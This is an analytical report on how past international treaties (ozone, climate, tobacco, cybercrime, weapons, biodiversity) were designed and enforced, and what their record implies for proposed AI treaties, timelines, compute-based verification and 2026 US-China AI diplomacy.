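Hybrid conventions contain some specific duties from the start, so the delay before a first protocol is a poor measure for them. The time to the first specific duty of any kind was 2.6 years for cybercrime, 3.1 for weapons, 4.3 for ozone and 4.8 for tobacco, whose packaging rules began to bind in 2008. It was 11.3 years for biodiversity and 15.6 for climate.

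However, speed does little if the duty is trivial. One of the weapons protocols that took effect in 1983 banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, which hardly any army wanted to use. It also matters which states the duty binds. Kyoto's caps never applied to the United States or China, most of the largest exporters of genetically modified crops stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. Only the ozone regime bound the most important states fairly quickly.

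### The 2022 review of treaty effects

In August 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a systematic review of research on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, who had also led the less favourable of the two main studies of the tobacco convention, directed the review. His team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that tried to measure a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to include in a meta-analysis, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

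Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* adds that some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and studies associated it with more child labour.

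The team also tested four features of treaty design. Transparency mechanisms make states share information, oversight bodies monitor states, complaint procedures handle grievances, and enforcement mechanisms impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion from treaty bodies. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were linked to better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside those two areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without them.

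The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security did, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. The finding rests on two treaties out of 33, so the effect of anything else unusual about those two would look like an effect of enforcement. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Poirier says these treaties worked with or without them.

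Another problem is what the review's averages can detect. Studies of treaties measure very different things, such as exports, torture and child deaths, so the team converted their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is ordinarily the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 3 per cent, with a standard error of 1, and another raises fish stocks by 6 per cent, with a standard error of 4:

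trade: 3 ÷ 1 = 3

fish: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Statisticians usually require a value of about 2, so only the trade result counts as significant, although the effect on fish is twice as large. Effects on trade are easier to detect than effects on fish or prisoners because customs offices record trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year. Trade flows are also close to what a trade treaty regulates, while a human rights treaty has to work through courts, police and prisons before anyone's treatment improves.

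Poirier and Hoffman accept part of this objection. They write that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and they call for better evidence. This makes their advice against new treaties harder to justify, because insufficient study is not evidence of failure. Their reply is that negotiations take up attention that governments could give to something else. McHardy likewise warns that treaties are expensive to negotiate and that the benefits come late. It is reasonable to conclude that those who want a new treaty bear the burden of proof, but that is a weaker claim than saying treaties fail.

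The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed in advance comparisons by policy area, enforcement mechanism and number of member countries, which guarded against choosing favourable ones after seeing the results. But this did not increase the number of treaties in each comparison.

Selection effects could bias the results in either direction. Down To Earth notes that one study of the Convention against Torture found signatories less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. Hoffman's team suggested that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for breaking them. But Nielsen and Simmons found almost no evidence that states received extra aid, economic agreements or public praise after ratifying four prominent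 human rights treaties. Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that recent findings of improvement after ratification may reflect long-term trends rather than the treaties' effects.

Finance treaties have the same problem. Beth Simmons found that states that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied that the rule mainly screened for states that already intended to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that its members were already willing does not show that it had no effect. The logic is sound, but it means the size of the effect depends on the statistical model.

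The review also found that effects were largest at signing, smaller at ratification and absent when treaties entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal duties do. The ozone and laser cases partly fit this explanation, since DuPont and the Pentagon changed their plans before the treaties entered into force. However, the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they had already decided to change.

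### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Hoffman's emphasis on enforcement revives a dispute from the 1990s. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states normally keep their treaty commitments and rarely break them deliberately. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and feel obliged to honour them, and officials follow the rules by default because they do not constantly recalculate the costs and benefits. They admitted that nobody can measure how well states comply overall, and they treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption.

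On this view, most breaches have other causes, such as ambiguous treaty wording, a government's lack of staff or money to comply, or the time it needs to change an industry. For example, four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of those that had not were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so punishing them would have been pointless. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits on American highways, where police accept an average speed about 10 miles an hour above the limit. Similarly, a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which is higher for nuclear weapons than for reporting.

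In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states mostly complied with treaties, but thought this was because most treaties require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it now plays easier pieces. Counting only the mistakes would wrongly suggest that rehearsals are useless.

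They also used a model of repeated bargaining to argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. A simplified version, with invented units, shows why. Suppose a treaty of depth d is worth d a year to each member, and a member that cheats gains an extra d² that year, because cheating pays more when everyone else is accepting tighter limits. The others respond by suspending the treaty for T years, which costs the cheat d a year. If governments value each year at 95 per cent of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

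d² ≤ d × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ)

A treaty of depth 1 needs the threat of a two-year suspension, one of depth 4 needs five years, and one of depth 10 needs 15. Even permanent suspension cannot sustain a treaty deeper than 19. In the original model, which starts from tariffs of 100 per cent, a 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

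Downs and colleagues found that few weakly enforced treaties were deep. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. World trade rules went much further, and their enforcement became stronger as they deepened. Until 1994, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization's members then agreed to deeper commitments and had rulings adopted automatically unless every member objected. This pattern fits the theory that stronger enforcement makes deeper commitments possible, but does not prove it, since governments that wanted more trade would probably have favoured both.

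Before 1994 the trade regime had authorised sanctions only once, but the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the disputes it brought between 1974 and 1994. The 2022 review classifies treaties by their written sanctions, so it can miss this kind of enforcement. That may partly explain why trade treaties seem to work without enforcement.

Each theory explains some of the later cases. China shut down illegal CFC-11 production after scientists exposed it, without any penalty, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Canada could meet its reporting duties under Kyoto but left when its target became too expensive. The landmine ban is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because its members destroyed millions of mines without facing any sanction for keeping them. But five states left it once the war in Ukraine made mines seem valuable, and the treaty provided no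 effective way to deter them from leaving. Assistance helps governments that want to comply but cannot, and does much less when a government would gain from breaking its promise.

Downs and colleagues also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They set this aside because governments knew little about how to bring those changes about. Solar power is now a partial counterexample, since subsidies helped make it cheap.

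### Starting broad or starting deep

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off between how many states join a treaty and how much it requires of them follows, in many cases, from assuming that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If three countries are willing to cut pollution by 40, 30 and 5 per cent, a uniform rule that keeps all three can require only 5. If each can have its own target, the third country can join without weakening the other two's commitments. Many scholars assume that a treaty with more members must require less, because consensus among many states tends to settle on what the least willing will accept. In the 2022 review, treaties negotiated by smaller groups had larger effects, which fits this view, although small groups may also have been more like-minded already.

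The climate treaties show the limits of giving countries different obligations. Kyoto gave developing countries no caps, which helped keep the United States out. Paris lets each government set its own target, and almost every state joined, but a government can promise what it already planned to do. Montreal also had different rules for poorer countries, but it delayed their duties rather than exempting them.

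Chayes and Chayes defend starting with a low level of obligation and raising it as states gain experience. Some economic theory supports them. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a model of a shared problem such as climate change, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Framework conventions are broad and shallow, but they have no end date, so the result may not apply to them. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth affects first agreements, where large groups of states want very different things, but should disappear in follow-up agreements.

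Follow-up agreements under framework conventions have mostly struggled. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused caps for Kyoto's second period. Fewer than half of the tobacco convention's members have joined its protocol, and very few states have ratified the second cybercrime protocol. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the clear exception. Only two dozen states signed it on its first day, but it already required a 50 per cent cut, and membership grew while the limits tightened.

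Starting with strict obligations also does not always bring in the states that matter. The Mine Ban Treaty required a complete ban from the start, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The Montreal Protocol differed because countries lost trade if they stayed out and received money if they joined. With those incentives in place, membership could grow while the obligations became stricter.

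### Treaty design or an easier problem

Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen had earlier proposed that treaties whose aims are not mainly economic need incentives that match participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups that push for implementation. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* of health workers used these conditions to explain why the code had failed. Four years after governments adopted it, most people interviewed in four rich countries said it had not significantly changed policy. Two of the three conditions depend largely on the politics of the problem, which treaty drafters can only partly influence.

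| Regime | Who had to change | Substitutes when duties began | Visible harm | Industry's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few dozen factories | Close to market | Sudden ozone hole | Main producers came to favour international limits |
| Climate | Billions of energy users | Few and expensive | Gradual, hard to trace to one source | Fossil fuel producers opposed |
| Biodiversity (modified crops) | Millions of farmers, few seed companies | Ordinary seed | Disputed | Exporters opposed |
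| Tobacco | Over a billion smokers, few large companies | Nicotine patches and gum | Severe, but decades later | Opposed |
| Cybercrime | Hidden criminals | Not applicable | Immediate losses | Companies were often victims |
| Weapons (blinding lasers) | Armies | Ordinary weapons | Easy to imagine | Armies had little use for them |

Only ozone and blinding lasers look favourable on nearly every count. Comparing ozone with climate, the usual textbook pair, can't separate the effects of treaty design from those of circumstances, because the Montreal Protocol both offered stronger incentives and addressed an easier problem. With six cases and at least as many possible explanations, any feature unique to ozone will seem to explain its success.

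A treaty's design also depends partly on the problem it addresses. Trade bans suited CFC producers, who did not want rivals outside the treaty to undercut them. The ozone parties found it unworkable to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and a carbon trade ban would face the same difficulty with almost everything that countries trade. Climate negotiators therefore could not easily have copied the trade bans, Montreal's strongest provision.

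Comparisons within a single problem are more useful. Downs and colleagues describe one involving oil tankers, which used to wash oily residue into the sea. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited these discharges, but tankers released three to 30 times the permitted amount. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. The problem and the industry were much the same, so the change in rules probably explains the improvement. But the new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, so the case does not show whether transparency or enforcement mattered more.

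The tobacco convention allows a similar comparison. Governments that joined early moved ahead of the rest on smoking bans and picture warnings, where the text and guidelines were fairly specific, but not on tax, where the text was vague. Politics could explain part of this difference, because finance ministries, rather than health ministries, control taxes.

China's emissions offer a partial test of whether the Montreal Protocol on ozone changed behaviour. Emissions of dichloromethane, which the protocol does not control, rose fast in the 2010s. Emissions of CFC-11, which it bans, also rose, but only until the government acted. Although the two chemicals have different uses and markets, the comparison makes it less likely that Chinese industry would have given up CFCs without a treaty.

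Other comparisons are between problems handled under the same treaty. In 1995, for example, the weapons convention's members banned blinding lasers but could not agree on landmines, which armies relied on.

The nature of the problem probably explains most of the difference in results between the ozone and climate treaties, since no treaty text could have provided cheap solar panels in 1997. Treaty design seems to matter most where governments could comply but would gain by not doing so. But the ozone record doesn't show how much of the Montreal Protocol's effect came from its trade bans and how much from its fund.

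The European Union's new charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods may eventually provide a better test of trade measures. Importers pay less if producers have already paid a carbon price at home, so governments whose industries export heavily to the EU have a reason to introduce one. Researchers could compare these governments' policies with those of similar countries that export little of these goods to Europe. Both groups face the same climate problem under the same treaties, so if their policies diverge after January 2026, that would be fairly good evidence that trade pressure works.

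## What the record implies for AI treaties

Proposals for a new AI treaty borrow selectively from these regimes. Supporters of a framework convention copy the two-step design of the ozone treaties and try to correct the faults of the climate and biodiversity treaties. Others would start with a narrow agreement between the leading AI states, modeled on nuclear arms control. Both approaches are difficult because AI may change more while parliaments are ratifying a treaty than cigarettes or refrigerants did in decades.

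### Two proposals for a framework convention

Villalobos and Maas want a convention open to every state, separate from the Council of Europe's, which they criticise for its exemptions and for mostly repeating existing duties. They propose a hybrid whose firm duties could include bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that many people could easily misuse. An international institution would check compliance from the start. If states refused that, the convention would at least set up a basic system for checking compliance that the COP could develop without a protocol.

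The convention would also list protocols that its parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, so that the COP began with an agenda. And it would reward compliance. Access to members' markets could depend on meeting common standards for managing AI risks, and access to some AI technology could depend on keeping the treaty's rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

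The record supports rewards for joining a treaty better than deadlines for negotiating further agreements. The Montreal Protocol's fund and its limits on trade with non-members probably helped to bring in China, India and South Korea. But a duty to negotiate cannot make governments agree. Members of the tobacco convention have not adopted a protocol on advertising, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament since 1970, but this has produced little in recent years.

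It is also unclear how many firm duties a hybrid could contain. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which states call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can endorse those words and still oppose every specific ban. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a similar statement in Delhi. The statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

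*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, proposes a thinner convention and a much stricter protocol. The convention would state three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making decisions about it legitimately. It would create a COP and leave other institutions for later, so that states could agree quickly. The paper sketches nine possible protocols and gives priority to one on safety, because the possible harm is greatest there and every state has an interest in avoiding it. That protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world.

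| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common rules, though states may set their own |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards, which could cover outside safety tests and protection against theft |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve |

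A political council would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would assess the risks and an agency would monitor compliance. If scientists disagreed about a system, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest taking guidance from industries such as nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. That limit would be far too loose for a global catastrophe. If ten AI systems each carried that risk for a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

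1 − 0.9999^(10 × 100) ≈ 9.5 per cent

The design resembles Vienna followed by Montreal, with a convention that nearly everyone can sign and a strict protocol that a core group adopts first. But Montreal's ratification threshold ensured that its core group included most of the big CFC users. An AI core group without the United States or China would leave a leading developer free to build whatever the members had banned. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that they do not yet know how to persuade those states to join.

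They argue that governments and companies will find it easier to promise to share the gains from AI before anyone has earned them. A fund based on such promises could help poorer countries as the Multilateral Fund did in the ozone regime. The promises would have to be compulsory, though, since companies have paid almost nothing into the voluntary Cali Fund for genetic data.

### A narrow treaty between the leading states

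The rival view is that the states with the most advanced AI, chiefly the United States and China, should first agree on a few limits that each can check. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a draft agreement of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would mainly limit the computing power used in training, and members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

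The best precedent is probably the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they took less than two weeks to agree on a ban that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty took effect in October, two months after signing, and more than 100 states eventually joined. But France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, and the superpowers moved their own tests underground.

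Some other arms treaties also took effect quickly. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences took four months from signature to entry into force, and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, which included inspections, took six. But the United States never ratified SALT II, and a 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests took 16 years to enter into force.

Villalobos and Maas concede that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have stronger and more specific mechanisms than framework conventions, but they worry that separate treaties would lead to fragmentation. They describe a future in which the United States and its allies agree on the safety of AI models while China leads a rival group of developing countries that cares more about sharing the benefits. A treaty between the United States and China would avoid that split, but every other state would be asked to accept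 rules it had not negotiated. India stayed out of the Budapest Convention for two decades partly because it had not helped negotiate it.

Their other objection, that detailed treaties are hard to amend, is weaker for a treaty with two members, who can amend it whenever both agree.

The two camps therefore disagree mostly about whether a convention has to come first. The ozone case suggests that legally it does not, because states adopted the Montreal Protocol before the Vienna Convention was in force. Two governments could also arrange a timetable and scientific workshops like those in the Vienna process without a convention.

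### A binding protocol in 2035

In the six older regimes, the first protocol took effect a median of 7.8 years after the convention. On that basis, an AI convention concluded in mid-2027 would have a binding protocol in the spring of 2035. The 2027 date is optimistic, since governments have not started negotiating a worldwide convention.

No regime took between 4.3 and 11.3 years, so the median describes no single case well. If AI followed the timeline of the three faster regimes, the protocol would take effect between August 2030 and October 2031. If it followed that of climate, biodiversity or tobacco, the protocol would take effect between late 2038 and late 2042.

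AI agents are improving on a much shorter timescale. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

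A percentage cannot pass 100, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

October 2025: 2.5 ÷ 97.5 = 0.026

November 2026: 41.3 ÷ 58.7 = 0.70

The odds implied by the agents' score rose about 27-fold in 13 months. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, which would require a further 13-fold rise. At the same pace, that would take ten months, and agents would pass 90 per cent in September 2027, soon after the imagined convention was signed. At a tenth of that pace, they would pass it in March 2035, just as the median protocol took effect.

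This extrapolates from two points on one benchmark, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. The index also measures commercial usefulness rather than danger. But the comparison also holds in the slower version, so it does not depend on the exact pace. The substances in the Montreal Protocol did not change while governments argued about them. CFC-11 was the same molecule in 1995 as in 1987, whereas a protocol on AI drafted in 2027 would probably govern systems quite unlike any its drafters had tested.

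This weakens one of the main arguments for the framework model, that it gives governments time to learn. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, and hard to control once they are clear. They take this as a reason to leave specific rules to later protocols, but it is equally a reason not to wait. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI similarly warned that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

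### Four ways to shorten the wait

Treaty designers have several established ways to save time. The dates below again assume that states conclude the convention in mid-2027.

| Route | Binding rules from |
|---|---|
| Convention first, protocol later, at the median pace | Spring 2035 |
| Protocol adopted with the convention, at the median pace of ratification | Late 2030 |
| Protocol adopted with the convention and ratified as fast as Montreal | Autumn 2028 |
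| Provisional application from signature | Mid-2027 |

Adopting the first protocol together with the convention, as governments did with the weapons convention in 1980, removes the years of bargaining between the two agreements. Ratification alone took a median of 3.4 years in the older regimes and 1.3 years for the Montreal Protocol. Joint adoption works only if governments are close to agreement, and the delegates who met in Vienna in 1985 were not.

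The ozone parties can tighten a limit by vote, without ratification. This adjustment procedure is the fastest in any of the six regimes, but it may still be slow for AI. The ozone limits agreed in 1995 took eight months to become binding. If AI agents could do 10 per cent of the freelance projects on the day of such a vote and kept improving at the pace of the past year, they could do about 46 per cent by the time the new limit took effect.

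An adjustment also cannot extend the treaty to anything it does not already cover. The United States and China are unlikely to let other members outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. A rule that both must be part of any majority would probably get them to sign, but it would give each a veto.

The law of treaties lets states apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it. The United States and Russia applied parts of their New START nuclear treaty from the day they signed it in 2010.

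A state can normally end provisional application by giving notice, so it suits duties that keep most of their value if a state leaves, such as sharing information about accidents. Some governments cannot apply a treaty provisionally without their parliaments' approval, and others have become wary of doing so. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, on the ground that it had been applying the treaty provisionally.

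Technical annexes hold the details most likely to go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists its most tightly controlled chemicals in an annex, which members can change by a simplified procedure. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the members added that family of chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. This took 27 months from the attack, even though hardly any government wanted to defend the weapon. An AI annex could contain the amount of training computation above which rules apply, the tests a developer must run and the form for reporting an accident.

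Each of these methods shortens the time between agreement and obligation. They do much less to shorten the time governments take to agree, which was the longer part of the delay for both biodiversity and tobacco.

### Few producers, but no substitute

AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A treaty could regulate these firms much as the Montreal Protocol regulated a few dozen chemical plants.

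Trade limits would also be workable if they applied to chips, computing services and AI models, but not if they covered every product that an unsafe AI system had helped to design. Those products could not be traced, just as the parties to the ozone treaty could not trace electronics cleaned with CFC solvents.

The United States already restricts which chips China can buy, but not to get China to join a treaty. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining, whereas the United States offers China no treaty that would end the chip controls if China joined. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy, because it was building up its own industry. Bessent thinks Chinese chip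 makers are probably many years behind. If so, access to chips is still a strong incentive for China to join a treaty, but it weakens as Chinese chip makers catch up.

The ozone analogy fails because AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell. Producers accepted the end of CFCs because they could sell other coolants for the same refrigerators. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's new coolants would be an equally capable system that its developers could show to be safe. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

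Verification is the other weak point. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, and no air sample can reveal the training of an AI model. Inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity instead, which works for very large projects. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ computing operations to train, on chips that can do 10¹⁵ a second and in practice run at 40 per cent of that speed:

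10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

Finishing the training in 100 days would take 29,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 40 megawatts, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide from satellites, grid operators and chip suppliers. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, then after three years the same training would need about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts, and the chips would fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

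On these assumptions, a fixed limit on computing power would stop working within a few years, so any such treaty would need a way to lower it quickly. Lowering the limit would also bring many more, smaller developers under the treaty, making the task less like regulating ozone-depleting chemicals. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that much of the technology for monitoring computing power is not ready and that reliable tests for dangerous capabilities do not yet exist.

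### Economic stakes, moving firms and military value

Governments are reluctant to limit the growth they expect from AI, as they are with fossil fuels. AI involves far fewer firms, which should make bargaining easier. But partial coverage may be less effective for AI. A climate treaty that covers 80 per cent of emissions can deal with roughly 80 per cent of the problem, because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm. An AI treaty that covered 80 per cent of the leading developers might remove much less than 80 per cent of the danger, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

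The climate record also suggests that governments could help by funding AI safety research without waiting for a treaty. German subsidies and Chinese factories made solar panels cheap, and this probably did more to reduce emissions than the Paris Agreement has. Public research funding might similarly make AI safety measures cheaper. It might not, though, because engineers already knew how solar panels worked in 1990, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a provably safe AI system.

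The tobacco industry may have answered strict laws in rich countries by marketing harder elsewhere. AI companies could also move, without relocating their staff, by renting computing power in another country. The US government is already worried about this, and in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on the overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Data centres take a long time to build and need a lot of electricity, so a wholesale move would be slower than shifting a cigarette advertising budget.

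The comparison with tobacco fails once a company publishes a model for anyone to download. Smugglers have to carry each cigarette across a border, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded model for almost nothing, and no government can recall it. A country also cannot protect its people on its own, the way Ireland could with its smoking ban, if someone abroad uses the model to attack their hospitals.

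The military value of AI makes the weapons convention the least encouraging precedent. States gave up blinding lasers because they had ordinary weapons that worked as well. Commanders who expect AI to help them decide faster than an enemy have no such alternative. AI is also harder to separate from civilian use, because an army can plan an operation with the same model a law firm uses to draft contracts. A treaty could hardly ban the model, so it would have to restrict particular uses.

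Governments have made some progress on uses of AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by doing so, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Compliance is also close to impossible to verify, because an outsider inspecting a missile silo cannot tell whether a human or a machine would give the order to launch.

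### What the major powers accept now

The United Nations has created forums for discussing AI but has not begun to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments and others could exchange experience and build common approaches, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The areas of emerging agreement were mostly broad, such as closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries and protecting children.

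UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua reports that the next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, warns that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

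The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 independent experts and produced its first report in three months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* draws on the experience of climate and biodiversity science to argue that such a panel needs independence from governments as well as their trust. The ozone regime's panels report to a meeting that can tighten limits, whereas the UN's AI panel informs a Dialogue that cannot adopt any.

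The US government opposes general limits on AI. Before receiving Xi at the White House in September 2026, President Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said that its development must always stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China has long favoured a UN-led institution for AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But supporting an institution is easier than accepting limits on one's own companies, and Xi did not offer any such limits.

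China also hosts its own high-level meeting on AI governance. Xi gave the keynote speech in Shanghai in July, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The meeting looks a little like the Chinese-led group that Villalobos and Maas feared, but it has produced no rival treaty.

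The EU is the only one of the three to have ratified a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's. GPPi had urged it to ratify early because the first members will design the COP. GPPi also pointed out that if those members adopt strict reporting rules, compliance would improve but new members might be put off. The EU's ratification cannot solve the problem with the other proposals, because it places no limits on American or Chinese developers unless they sell in Europe, where the AI Act already applies.

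Washington and Beijing have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. At their September summit, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

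The channel can be compared to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, weeks before the test ban. That sequence is mildly encouraging for those who want a narrow treaty first. But the hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and after five years of talks about testing.

On 20 November 2026, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without them. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding,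 and that American companies had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.
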